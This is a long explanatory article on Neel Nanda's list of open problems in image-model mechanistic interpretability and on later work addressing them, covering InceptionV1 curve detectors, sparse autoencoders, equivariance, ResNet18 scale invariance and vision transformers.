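# Neel Nanda's open problems in image model interpretability, and what became of them

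## What the list asked, and why study image models

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained neural network runs by studying its weights and activations. No one writes or documents this algorithm, because training produces it by adjusting millions of weights until the network performs well. Much of the field's early work dealt with image classifiers, especially InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a 2014 convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Chris Olah and the interpretability team at OpenAI led most of this work, and the online journal Distill published it as the Circuits thread. By late 2022 most of the field had moved on to language models.

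In the winter of 2022–23, Neel Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence of posts for newcomers looking for a first research project. Nanda specializes in language models and wrote TransformerLens, a software library for examining them. The eighth post, *200 COP in MI*, covers image models and lists 18 problems, numbered 7.1 to 7.18 because the first post was an introduction with no problems.

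Nanda graded every problem by difficulty. An A problem should take a beginner with some preparation a few days to two weeks. A B problem is also within a beginner's reach but needs at least several weeks. A C problem could fill a two- to three-month internship, and he advised beginners against trying one. A D problem was only a rough, ambitious idea, and anyone who took it on would first have to define the project. A range such as B–C means he saw an easy version and a hard one. A star marks a problem that excited him. He called the stars entirely subjective and warned that the time estimates were guesses.

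### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is one unit of a layer. In a convolutional network, it is a whole channel, meaning the activations that one filter produces at every position in the image. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as an edge at a certain angle or a floppy ear. One neuron may represent a feature alone, or several may represent it together. A circuit is a set of features, with the weights between them, that together perform an identifiable computation. The standard example is the circuit behind InceptionV1's curve detectors, which are neurons that each respond to curves of one orientation. Olah's team understood this circuit well enough to write its weights by hand.

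To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often use feature visualization. A neuron, at a given position, is a function *a* that takes an image *x* and returns a number. Pixel values vary continuously, so one can compute how a tiny change to each pixel would alter that number. Starting from noise, one then repeats the step

x ← x + η ∇ₓa(x)

where η is a small step size. Each step nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the activation fastest, and the noise gradually turns into a picture of whatever excites the neuron. The method does not carry over directly to text, because no word is infinitesimally different from another. Finding the strings that most excite a neuron on the text side of a model takes some other kind of search, which is the subject of problem 7.13.

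Many neurons give no clean picture because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own overlapping combination of neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. When one feature is active at strength 1, it registers as −0.5 along each of the other two directions. A network that cuts negative values off at zero can ignore this interference if the features seldom occur together. However, neither neuron can be interpreted on its own.

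Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to undo superposition. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, gives the decomposition as

x ≃ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here *x* is no longer an image but the vector of activations at one image position. The vector *b* is a constant offset, *dᵢ* is the direction that stands for feature *i*, and *fᵢ(x)* is how strongly that feature is present. Gorton's dictionaries hold between two and eight times as many directions as the layer has neurons. With so many to choose from, an SAE could reproduce *x* in countless ways, so the training objective adds a penalty on using them. Writing x̂ for the reconstruction, training minimises

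‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most of the *fᵢ* to zero. Its factor ‖dᵢ‖ prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty simply by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. A larger λ yields fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Neither term directly rewards interpretability, so a researcher still has to look at images and judge whether a direction means anything.

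Visualizations and SAEs show what a network represents, while activation patching tests what causes its output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024), a post on which Nanda collaborated, gives an example from a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Patching the output of a single attention head (a component that moves information between patches) at one position flipped the model's answer from tabby cat to Border collie. The demonstration used chosen pictures, and Joseph listed as an open question whether the same head determines the choice between cats and dogs in other images.

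### The eighteen problems

Three of the problems are about how far the methods developed on InceptionV1 carry over to other classifiers. These are ResNets, in which each block adds its output to a running sum that interpretability researchers call the residual stream; vision transformers; and ConvNeXt, a later convolutional design with ideas from both. Six problems build on the Circuits thread. Four are about CLIP, a pair of encoders that scores how well an image and a caption match. OpenAI researchers had found neurons in CLIP for concepts such as Halloween and Donald Trump. Two more problems are about InceptionV1, and the last three are about diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

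| No. | Problem | Grade | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Reverse engineer ResNets | B–C | ★ |
| 7.2 | Combine transformer and image circuits techniques on vision transformers; see which break | B–C | ★ |
| 7.3 | Reverse engineer ConvNeXt | C | |
| 7.4 | Hand-code curve detectors, including colour; measure how much performance returns | B–C | ★ |
| 7.5 | Hand-code other circuits, starting with early vision | C | ★ |
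| 7.6 | Apply causal scrubbing to the curve circuit | D | ★ |
| 7.7 | Look for equivariance in late layers | B | ★ |
| 7.8 | Explain examples of polysemantic neurons | C | ★ |
| 7.9 | Browse the weights for circuits and recurring motifs | A–B | |
| 7.10 | CLIP: how sparse are the weights between adjacent layers, and do they show how neurons are built? | B | ★ |
| 7.11 | CLIP: rigorously reverse engineer any circuit | B–C | ★ |
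| 7.12 | CLIP: understand the attention heads on the image side | B–C | ★ |
| 7.13 | CLIP: refine the search for text that most activates a neuron | B | |
| 7.14 | Train InceptionV1 with saved checkpoints: do curve detectors form suddenly? | C | |
| 7.15 | Does activation patching work on InceptionV1? | B | ★ |
| 7.16 | Diffusion: apply feature visualization to the neurons | B–C | ★ |
| 7.17 | Diffusion: are there neurons for artistic style? | B | ★ |
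| 7.18 | Diffusion: do different circuits act at different noise levels? | B | |

Thirteen of the 18 problems have a star. The only one rated D is 7.6, which is to extend causal scrubbing to image models. Causal scrubbing, an algorithm from the research group Redwood, tests a claimed circuit by swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the claim implies that the swap should make no difference. This requires inputs that differ in exactly one respect, which is manageable with sentences, where one can change a single name, but much harder with photographs. Nanda expected the extension to take significant conceptual work before anyone ran an experiment.

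Problem 7.7 is about equivariance, which means that transforming the input, for example by rotating it, transforms the activations in a simple, matching way. Curve detectors form an equivariant family, with one neuron for each orientation, so anyone who understands one has in effect understood the rest. Early layers have simple symmetries of rotation, reflection and colour. Nanda wondered whether late layers have more conceptual ones, and pointed to detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs as a starting point.

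Several entries include a first step. For ResNets, Nanda suggested running feature visualization on any open-source model to see what it produces. For vision transformers, he suggested looking at the attention patterns of the first layers, visualizing the neurons, and applying direct logit attribution (a measure of how much each component adds to each output score) to the neurons of the final layer. Most entries, though, leave open what would count as an answer. "Can you hand-code any other circuits?" can be answered with a clear yes, but "What interesting patterns and motifs can you find?" can't, so anyone asking today whether the list has been solved has to decide what counts as solved.

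### Is the work worth doing?

Nanda opened the post by saying that image models were outside his expertise and that he would not be surprised by errors in it. His goal was to understand a human-level frontier model well enough to help align it, and he thought language models were far more likely than image models to be a core part of such a system. He guessed that, other things being equal, marginal effort should go to language models.

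Nanda argued for studying image models because of what they could teach about neural networks in general. One question was how much of the work on transformers would still be useful if the field switched to a new architecture. InceptionV1 is a good test because it differs from a language model in most of the ways that might matter: its input is continuous, it has no attention heads or residual stream, and it classifies images rather than generating text. A technique that works on both is less likely to depend on the quirks of either. He also wanted to know whether circuits are universal, meaning that separately trained networks learn the same ones, because that determines whether interpreting one model makes the next easier to interpret. For multimodal models such as CLIP, he asked how a network maps pictures and words into one shared space. Finally, he thought the best research often comes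 from following one's curiosity, so anyone drawn to image circuits should feel free to work on them.

The same question came up again in March 2024 in the comments under Joseph's post. Joseph had called it crucial for safety to build up interpretability research outside language, since frontier models were becoming multimodal. One commenter accepted such work as a reasonable way to diversify but objected to "crucial". The commenter wrote that the world will eventually need fusion plants in many countries, but that it would be odd to insist now that research on building them extend beyond the United States, when the main obstacle is getting fusion to work at all. The commenter thought mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, meaning that it had not beaten existing methods at a specific task, even in a test bed.

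Another commenter replied that some insights might apply to every kind of model but be easier to find in image models. Small image generators can do impressive things. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, is much smaller than a language model of comparable ability, and the autoencoder inside it, which compresses and restores pictures, is smaller still. Some image tasks also have a known best output. An ideal autoencoder returns exactly the picture it received, so researchers can measure every error. Nobody knows the ideal next-word probabilities for a language model, so researchers can only judge whether a change in them looks sensible.

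The fusion comparison assumes that it matters little where the first demonstration happens. If one is easier to get with images, then working on them is a way to address the feasibility problem, and the analogy fails. The comments offered no evidence either way. The reply also gives Nanda's list only limited support, because its author was thinking mainly of generative and autoencoding models and said that classifiers, like language models, have no known ideal output. Only problems 7.16 to 7.18 concern generators. Most of the others concern classifiers and CLIP, and the case for studying those still depends on Nanda's hope that techniques and circuits transfer.

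The second commenter also suspected that language makes interpretability look easier than it is. Researchers pick a concept that already has a name and look for its circuit. If a network has learned concepts that nobody has named, researchers working this way will miss them or dismiss them as noise. Pictures are full of structure that people recognise but cannot name, so researchers studying image models would have to face the problem early. Joseph agreed and suggested that language might be the special case and perception the general one, but conceded that these were intuitions that had not yet been stated formally.

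### The tools

Nanda recommended tools that mostly came out of the Distill work. On the OpenAI Microscope website, anyone can look up a neuron in one of several vision models and see its feature visualization next to the dataset images that activate it most. Weight Explorer, which he called somewhat janky, displays the weights between each InceptionV1 neuron and the neurons in the layers before and after it. He expected people to tackle problem 7.7 by searching Microscope and problem 7.9 by browsing Weight Explorer, without training or even running a model.

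A known problem with this style of work is that the images that activate a neuron most can suggest a clear meaning that doesn't hold at lower activations. Gorton therefore divides the range between zero and a feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and samples images at random from each. Anyone who finds a promising family of neurons in Microscope needs a similar check before claiming equivariance, because the site's top examples alone cannot rule out that a neuron is polysemantic.

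The original library for running feature visualization is Lucid, from OpenAI's old interpretability team. Lucid depends on the first version of the TensorFlow framework, and in 2022–23 Nanda was already advising readers not to bother learning it. He recommended Lucent, a version of Lucid for the newer framework PyTorch, and mentioned Captum, a general PyTorch interpretability library that can also visualize neurons.

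Gorton wanted to study the exact network from the Circuits thread, so compared Lucent's InceptionV1 with the TensorFlow original. The conversion had introduced small differences in the local response normalisation layer, which scales down each neuron's activation according to how active neighbouring channels are at the same position. Every later layer receives the result, and the differences changed the model's behaviour significantly. Gorton submitted a correction to Lucent's maintainers. Anyone who had used the uncorrected model to extend the hand-coded curve detectors (7.4) would have measured recovered performance on a slightly altered version of the network in the Distill articles.

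The reading list has aged better than the software. It consists of the Circuits articles, including one on visualizing weights that comes with code; the earlier Distill pieces *Feature Visualization*, *Building Blocks of Interpretability* and *Activation Atlas*; and a request for research proposals in which, Nanda said, Olah set out the open questions far better than he could. Nanda also suggested adapting his own TransformerLens, which attaches hooks to a model. Hooks are small functions that read or overwrite an activation while the model runs, as activation patching requires. He thought the design could be extended to image models, especially vision transformers, with some work, and Joseph did that work in the Prisma library.

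### The list after 2023

To keep people from duplicating each other's work, Jay Bailey put all the problems in the sequence into a spreadsheet where readers could sign up for a problem or report results. A version on the document platform Coda, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has 339 rows, more than the 200 in the sequence's title, with columns for existing work, work in progress and help wanted. It simplifies Nanda's grades by leaving out the stars and listing most B–C problems as C, though it lists 7.16 as B.

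As of March 2026, the 18 image problems had no entries in any of the tracker's three columns. A few problems on language models and toy networks had names beside them, the latest dated April 2024. The tracker includes only what people entered in it, and people soon stopped adding entries, so an empty row doesn't mean that nobody worked on the problem. Gorton's 2024 paper deals directly with polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, the subject of problem 7.8, but the row for 7.8 is empty.

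Nanda withdrew his recommendation on 19 July 2024. In a note at the head of the sequence, he called it fairly out of date, hoped it would remain useful for historical reasons, and said he no longer considered it a reliable source of problems worth working on. As an example of what it lacked, he gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which he then considered one of the more interesting areas of the field. This omission matters for the image list because problems 7.7, 7.8, 7.10, 7.16 and 7.17 all study neurons, which are often the wrong unit if superposition is common. The same questions can be asked about the directions of an SAE, where one can look for equivariant families or artistic styles just as well.

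A replacement list for image models already existed by then. Joseph had ended the March 2024 post with open problems in vision, sorted from easy exploration to advanced investigation. They include separating superposed neurons in vision transformers with SAEs, finding sudden transitions during training, and comparing CLIP with ordinary vision transformers. InceptionV1 does not appear among them. In the one line on diffusion models, Joseph calls for laying the groundwork for analysing them, because their repeated denoising steps would require a larger conceptual leap.

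In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled the views of a large group of researchers, including Nanda, into a review of the whole field's open problems for the funder Schmidt Sciences. Much of the review covers the field's methods and foundations, whereas Nanda's sequence offered projects that a newcomer could start within a week.

Nanda's expectations had also become more guarded. By 2025 he was arguing that no single approach will guarantee alignment and that developers should combine several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability. Researchers can already read many concepts from a model's activations, from the Golden Gate Bridge to the option of deceiving the user. On this view, catching 90% of the concepts 90% of the time would be valuable if other methods caught the rest. He had set a higher standard in Problem 7.11, where he asked for a circuit in CLIP worked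 out as rigorously as the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

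## InceptionV1: curve detectors, neuron families and polysemantic neurons

The curve detectors became a standard of rigour because Olah's team tested them in several independent ways. The team was trying to settle a dispute about whether the parts of a network are meaningful. *Zoom In* (2020), the essay that opened the Circuits thread, argued that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms, while other researchers doubted that even single neurons stood for anything meaningful. Curves made a good test case because they are easy to draw and only slightly more complex than edges, which most researchers agreed networks detect. They also appear early enough in the network that researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels. The work took months instead of the week the team had expected.

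### How the team identified curve detectors

Ten of the curve detectors are in mixed3b, InceptionV1's fifth layer. Each responds gradually less as a curve turns away from its preferred orientation. Photographs alone could not establish that these neurons detect curves. For example, many of the images that activated one of them, mixed3b/n/379, most strongly contained clocks, so it might have been a clock detector.

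The team therefore drew its own curves, varied their orientation and radius separately, and recorded each neuron's response. Simple drawings raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colouring or filling in the shapes made little difference. Angles activated the neurons less than curves did, and the response grew as the team rounded off the corner. The drawings also exposed a weakness, as barely visible changes in orientation or radius could shift an activation by several standard deviations.

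A neuron's tuning curve plots its response against orientation. The ten neurons have overlapping, bell-shaped tuning curves, so as one stops firing, the next starts. Drawn around a circle, the curves look like petals, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team thought "double curve" neurons, which respond to two different orientations, helped fill these gaps.

A curve detector could still be doing something unrelated at lower activations. To test this, Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated mixed3b/n/379. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, because maps of what had driven the neuron showed faint curves in many images Cammarata had not labelled as curves. This reasoning is somewhat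 circular, since the maps come from the network under test.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

A curve is almost straight over a short distance, so a neuron can detect one by adding up the responses of line and edge neurons at neighbouring positions, with positive weights where a line's angle fits the curve and negative weights where it fits a curve bending the other way. InceptionV1 does this gradually, over several layers. Curve detectors in the third and fourth layers still respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees. The team called these responses echoes, and they are gone by mixed3b.

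In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) worked out the curve-detection algorithm from the weights, then wrote a small network by hand that carries it out. When they showed both sets of neurons the same synthetic curves, the handmade neurons' responses approximated those of the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

A stricter test is to put the handmade neurons into InceptionV1 and see whether the rest of the network still works. In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda wrote that the circuit had about 50,000 parameters and that the swap mostly recovered the original performance. Problem 7.4 is to find out how much a better version, such as one that includes colour, could recover. The natural detectors respond to curves of any colour, but their feature visualizations show opposite hues on the two sides of the curve, so they probably use colour contrast as well.

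No one appears to have published better hand-coded curve detectors for InceptionV1 or to have hand-coded another of its circuits (7.5). The closest work is a patent, *Curvature selective convolution filters for visual processing*, which describes building curve-selective filters into a convolutional network in advance. Much as in InceptionV1, a layer of orientation-selective neurons feeds further layers that respond to curved segments and nearly straight contours. However, the filters are meant for new networks, so the patent doesn't show how much of InceptionV1's performance a person could rebuild.

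### A double-curve neuron taken apart

The double-curve neurons are a convenient example for problem 7.8, on polysemantic neurons. If one of them, mixed3b/n/359, responds to two orientations because of superposition, an SAE should be able to separate the two.

Gorton trained SAEs on InceptionV1's first five layers, using activations from ten positions in each training photograph. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often. Training used about 10 million distinct activations and passed over them about 500 times, for a total of 5 billion.

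Three SAE features had the strongest weights on neuron 359. Two were curve detectors, one for each orientation, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a higher sparsity penalty λ. As λ rose, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell and the two single-curve features' maximum activations grew.

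The form of the penalty explains why a spurious double-curve feature would shrink. Suppose a left-hand curve adds 3 units of activation to neuron 359, which right-hand curves also activate, and 4 units to other neurons that respond only to left-hand curves. A single left-curve feature can cover both parts with a vector of length √(3² + 4²) = 5, for a penalty of 5λ. An SAE that uses a double-curve feature for neuron 359 and a second feature for the other neurons has a penalty of (3 + 4)λ = 7λ for the same reconstruction. A higher λ gives this difference more weight in the loss, so training shifts activation towards the single-curve features.

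This is still weaker than a causal test. A high penalty can also suppress a feature that the network uses, and Gorton did not check whether later layers treat the two orientations separately.

The SAEs also found curve detectors that no single neuron represents. Gorton repeated the synthetic-curve test on the SAE features and found that some closely matched known neurons, while others filled several of the gaps in the orientations those neurons covered. The SAEs also split other polysemantic neurons into separate features. One in the second layer, which Olah's team had been unable to categorise, contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex striped patterns. Gorton presented these as examples and stated that the paper did not try to show systematically that they were typical.

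From mixed3a onwards, each InceptionV1 layer has parallel branches with filters of different sizes. To save computation, Gorton trained the mixed3b SAE only on the branch with 5×5 filters, which limits its results. Gorton later trained an SAE on the whole layer and found that many features were spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight in the 5×5 branch. An SAE trained on one branch will miss features that depend on several, but curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so they were probably affected less than most.

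### Neuron families in early and late layers

Problem 7.7, on equivariance, grew out of *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), a Circuits article about neurons that are transformed copies of one another. Olah's team found such families by inspecting neurons one at a time. Gorton automated the search in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024).

The method starts by making 32 versions of each photograph: 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees, and their mirror images. It records the activations of mixed3b at the matching position in every version and joins them into one long vector of 32 blocks. A group crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that receives only the block for the original photograph, x₀, and learns to predict all 32:

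f(x₀) = ReLU(Wₑx₀ + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f(x₀) + b_d

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a sparsity penalty again keeps most features inactive. Each feature *i* has a dictionary vector *dᵢ*, also made of 32 blocks, which records how the layer's activations change as the image turns or flips. Rotating or reflecting a feature therefore amounts to rearranging its blocks. To measure whether two features are versions of the same thing, Gorton takes their greatest similarity under any of the 32 transformations *g*:

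Sᵢⱼ = max_g cos(dᵢ, g(dⱼ))

For example, two detectors for curves 90 degrees apart have different dictionary vectors. Shifting one vector's blocks by four steps lines the two up, and the score rises towards 1.

When Gorton grouped features by this score, the clusters largely matched the families that Olah's team had proposed. The features of an ordinary SAE on the same layer formed less distinct groups. Comparing the blocks within one feature also gives that feature's symmetry. A curve feature matches itself only after a 360-degree turn, whereas a line feature also matches itself after 180 degrees. Both results follow from simple geometry, so they are a good check on the method but add little to what is known about InceptionV1.

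Nanda had asked about late layers, but mixed3b is an early one. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) provides the best evidence from later layers. Bozoukov trained SAEs on the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, keeping exactly 32 features active at a time so that no sparsity penalty was needed. In mixed4b and mixed4c, he found features for animals facing left and for animals facing right, much like the dog detectors Nanda had suggested as a starting point. He identified these features from examples but did not test whether flipping an image switches which one activates. A group crosscoder could be used for this test without modification, since its 32 transformations already include mirror images.

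Group crosscoders would have more difficulty finding the more conceptual symmetries that Nanda hoped for, because they require a transformation that works on every image. Gorton suggests extending them to scaling and hue rotation, but no simple operation turns any picture of a puppy into a picture of the adult dog. Gorton also notes that an ordinary SAE separates feature families more clearly in mixed5b, a much later layer, than in mixed3b. This suggests that late layers have families, though their members need not be transformed copies of one another.

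*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect symmetry at every depth. It proves that if a whole network is equivariant, so is each of its layers, provided that the network is identifiable, which roughly means that the function it computes determines its weights, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering the neurons. For example, if flipping an image never changes a network's answer, then flipping the first layer's weights gives a second set of weights for the same function. If the two sets can differ only by a renumbering, flipping the image must rearrange the neurons in each layer. Without an assumption of this kind, counterexamples exist. The paper applies the theorem to simple feed-forward and attention networks. InceptionV1 is at best approximately invariant to flips, so problem 7.7 still needs an experiment.

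### One curve feature or many?

The extra curve detectors make it unclear how many there are in total. Olah's team counted ten neurons in mixed3b, Gorton found more features with an SAE, and a larger dictionary might reveal still more. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that there is only one curve feature, with orientation as an internal coordinate. The paper comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, and Cammarata is a co-author. Gorton had already mentioned evidence in 2024 that the curve features form a manifold, a continuous shape in the space of activations.

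Fel and colleagues replace the single directions of an SAE with blocks of directions:

x ≃ Σ_g z_g D_g

Here *D_g* contains the *b* directions of block *g*, and *z_g* is a vector of *b* coordinates. In one version, only a fixed number of blocks stay active, those whose *z_g* has the largest norm. The norm measures how strongly a concept is present, and the coordinates show which variant it is. In InceptionV1, a single 16-dimensional block stayed active for curves of every orientation.

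This is why the authors call the separate SAE features an artifact of the method. The simplest representation of an orientation θ is a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), and reproducing every point exactly takes two active directions. An SAE can approximate each point with one active direction if it assigns a direction to each slice of the circle. With 8 evenly spaced directions, the worst-placed curve is 22.5 degrees from the nearest one, and the reconstruction loses sin²(22.5°), or about 15%, of the point's squared length. With 16 directions, the worst loss is about 4%. The number of "curve detectors" therefore depends partly on the size of the SAE's dictionary, even if the network contains just one circle.

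In a test on synthetic data built from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, Fel and colleagues confirmed that SAEs break up curved features. A single block recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape on average. An ordinary SAE recovered about 53%, even when it was allowed several directions for a curved shape. The test cannot show whether InceptionV1 itself represents curves as one shape.

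Fel and colleagues then looked at how the block represents orientation. As a synthetic curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed loop that decomposes into Fourier modes. Mode 1 repeats every 360 degrees and accounts for 59% of the variance, mode 2 repeats every 180 degrees and accounts for 18%, and mode 3 repeats every 120 degrees and accounts for 12%. They suggest that curve neurons that respond to opposite orientations read from mode 2.

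Enough Fourier modes can describe any loop, so the higher modes might have been noise. To check, Fel and colleagues passed two artificial inputs through the same block, one with only mode 1 and the other with mode 1 plus random noise that had as much variance as everything they had removed.

| Share of variance (%) | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw curve response | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
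| Output of the curve block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Baseline: mode 1 only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Baseline: mode 1 plus matched noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Modes 2 and 3 are hundreds of times larger than in the noise baseline, and larger still in the raw response, so they come from InceptionV1, not the block or noise.

This does not show that the separate detectors are an artifact, because a set of separate detectors would also produce higher modes. If every detector has the same bell-shaped tuning curve with standard deviation σ, in radians, mode *k*'s share of the variance is proportional to exp(−k²σ²). For a σ of 20 degrees, the first four modes would have about 43, 30, 16 and 7% of the variance, close to the raw response in the table. Testing the artifact claim would require a baseline that includes such a set of detectors, and neither of the two baselines does.

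Both descriptions may be accurate, since the activations of ten overlapping detectors also trace a continuous loop as a curve rotates. The SAE's slices can fairly be called an artifact if another dictionary would divide the circle differently. But the ten neurons are part of the network, which applies its cut-off at zero to each of them separately. One could test which description is more useful by moving the activations along the loop and observing how later layers respond, much as Fel and colleagues steer pictures in the image generator SDXL.

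### Finding and testing other circuits

Before Nanda suggested browsing for circuits this way (7.9), Olah's team had used the weights to trace a car detector in mixed4c back to the three mixed4b neurons with the largest weights into it. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) had already described an automatic alternative, which extracts a circuit by removing weights while preserving a chosen feature.

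Bozoukov traced a circuit between SAE features instead of neurons. It starts in mixed4b, where the features for left-facing and right-facing animals both feed a mixed4c feature for animal faces. That feature feeds three in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. To find a link, Bozoukov deleted the activation vector most closely related to a feature, looked for the vector in the next layer that changed most, and matched it to a feature by cosine similarity. This method finds the strongest link but doesn't measure how much of the later feature that link explains.

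Bozoukov also found a recurring pattern of the kind Nanda was looking for. From mixed4b to mixed4e, the 5×5 branches mostly contain animal features. Those in mixed4b are largely about pose and position, while those in mixed4d and mixed4e are specific to species. Bozoukov again supports this with examples. The animal-face feature has about 40% of its norm in the 5×5 branch, but Bozoukov gives no figure for a feature spread evenly across the layer, so it is hard to tell how specialised the animal-face feature is.

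The closest published work to problem 7.15, on activation patching, uses deletion. Deleting an activation shows that a later feature depends on an earlier one, whereas patching in an activation from another image can show which property of the image matters. No one appears to have published a patching experiment on InceptionV1. A photograph of an animal and its mirror image would be a natural pair to use. One could copy the activations of the left-facing and right-facing features from one image to the other and see whether later features respond as if the animal had turned round.

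Causal scrubbing (7.6) would be a more demanding test. In *200 COP in MI Techniques Tooling and Automation*, the post before the one on image models, Nanda stressed that after finding a circuit, researchers must verify that the network really works that way. Causal scrubbing turns the explanation into a list of permitted activation swaps. Suppose the claim is that a curve detector depends only on line neurons whose angles follow the curve. The researcher would replace each of those neurons' activations with one from another image that has a line at the same angle and position, and replace the activations of all other input neurons with those from random images. If the explanation is complete, the curve detector should behave as before, and any loss of performance measures what the explanation leaves out.

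No one appears to have published an attempt to apply this to the curve circuit. Synthetic curves would supply the controlled inputs that Nanda thought were missing, although a circuit that passes with them might still fail with photographs.

Problem 7.14, on whether curve detectors form suddenly during training, also appears to be untouched. Someone would have to train InceptionV1 again and save copies along the way. The measurement would be simple, since the synthetic curves can be used to make a tuning plot for each copy. Deciding what to track would be harder, because an individual neuron's tuning might sharpen abruptly while the layer as a whole comes to represent orientation gradually. A study that followed only the ten known neurons could therefore mistake a slow process for a sudden one.

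## ResNets, vision transformers and CLIP

Circuits in InceptionV1 are comparatively easy to follow because each layer receives its input only from the layer before it. A ResNet has a second route. Each block computes a change to its input and adds the change to the input itself:

x′ = ReLU(x + f(x))

Here *x* is the block's input and *f* is the convolutions inside it. The running total is the residual stream. The addition works channel by channel, so a researcher can ask what a block contributes to any one channel.

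### Scale invariance in ResNet18

Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, applied feature visualization, Nanda's suggested first step for problem 7.1, to ResNet18, the smallest member of the ResNet family. A classifier needs some invariance to scale because a dog should get the same label whether the camera is near or far. Longon hypothesized that adding a block's output to its input provides this invariance. A channel in the input would respond to a small version of a feature, such as a spotted texture. The block would add a response to a larger version, and the sum would respond to both.

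For each channel, Longon generated feature visualizations for the block's input, for its output before the addition, and for the sum. A channel passed if doubling the size of the input's visualization increased the response of the block's output, and if the sum's responses to the small-scale and large-scale pictures differed by no more than a factor of 1.5. In block 2.1, 23 of the 128 channels passed, and in block 3.1, 46 of the 256 did, about 18% in each. Six channels passed in one other block and two in another, and none passed in the rest.

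Longon then replaced the activations of the passing channels with their averages and measured accuracy on photographs enlarged by various amounts, and did the same with an equal number of random channels that had failed the test. Scale-invariant channels might be more useful in general, so for block 2.1 Longon used only random channels whose removal did more damage on ordinary photographs than removing the scale-invariant ones. Such channels were rare in block 3.1, so Longon loosened the rule slightly there. Removing the scale-invariant channels did disproportionate harm at every enlargement, though the effect was small.

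Both conditions depend on artificial images, and Longon left tests with photographs for later work. The study also did not trace the weights. If a channel adds two sizes of one feature, the circuits that compute the two sizes should also be scaled copies of each other, and confirming this would provide much stronger evidence.

Feature visualization still worked with one adjustment. The usual method shifts the image randomly at every step, which makes the final picture more readable. In some early blocks, these shifts made the target neuron's activation unreliable, so Longon reduced or dropped them and accepted less readable pictures. Longon did not study ConvNeXt, the subject of problem 7.3, but ConvNeXt's blocks also add their output to their input, so much of the same test should work there.

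### Which techniques survive in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each into a vector with a linear map, and adds information about the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. A 224 × 224 pixel image with 32-pixel patches gives 7 × 7 = 49 patches, or 50 positions with the class token. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLPs (small feed-forward networks) process each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream. After the last block, the classifier uses only the class token.

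Joseph and Nanda, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, worked through problem 7.2 in 2024, which makes their post the direct sequel to the list. Techniques that use only the residual stream transfer well. The final class token is a sum of contributions *cⱼ* from heads and MLPs, so if *w* holds the classifier's weights for "tabby cat", the raw score for that class is, apart from a normalisation step,

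w · (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) = w · c₁ + w · c₂ + … + w · cₙ

Each term is the direct logit attribution of one component. Activation patching transfers for a similar reason, since a researcher can overwrite one head's output without editing anything else.

Techniques that depend on word order are harder to transfer to vision transformers. In most language models a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so information flows in one direction. Image patches can attend to each other in both directions, so it can be unclear which way information moved between two patches. Induction heads in language models find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. An image has no "earlier" or "next" patch, so this definition doesn't apply.

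The logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to activations from the middle of the network, only partly transfers to image models. The classifier has 1,000 categories, compared with about 50,000 tokens in a language model's vocabulary. A yellow patch on a goldfinch could mean "yellow", "wing" or "bird", but few of these are categories.

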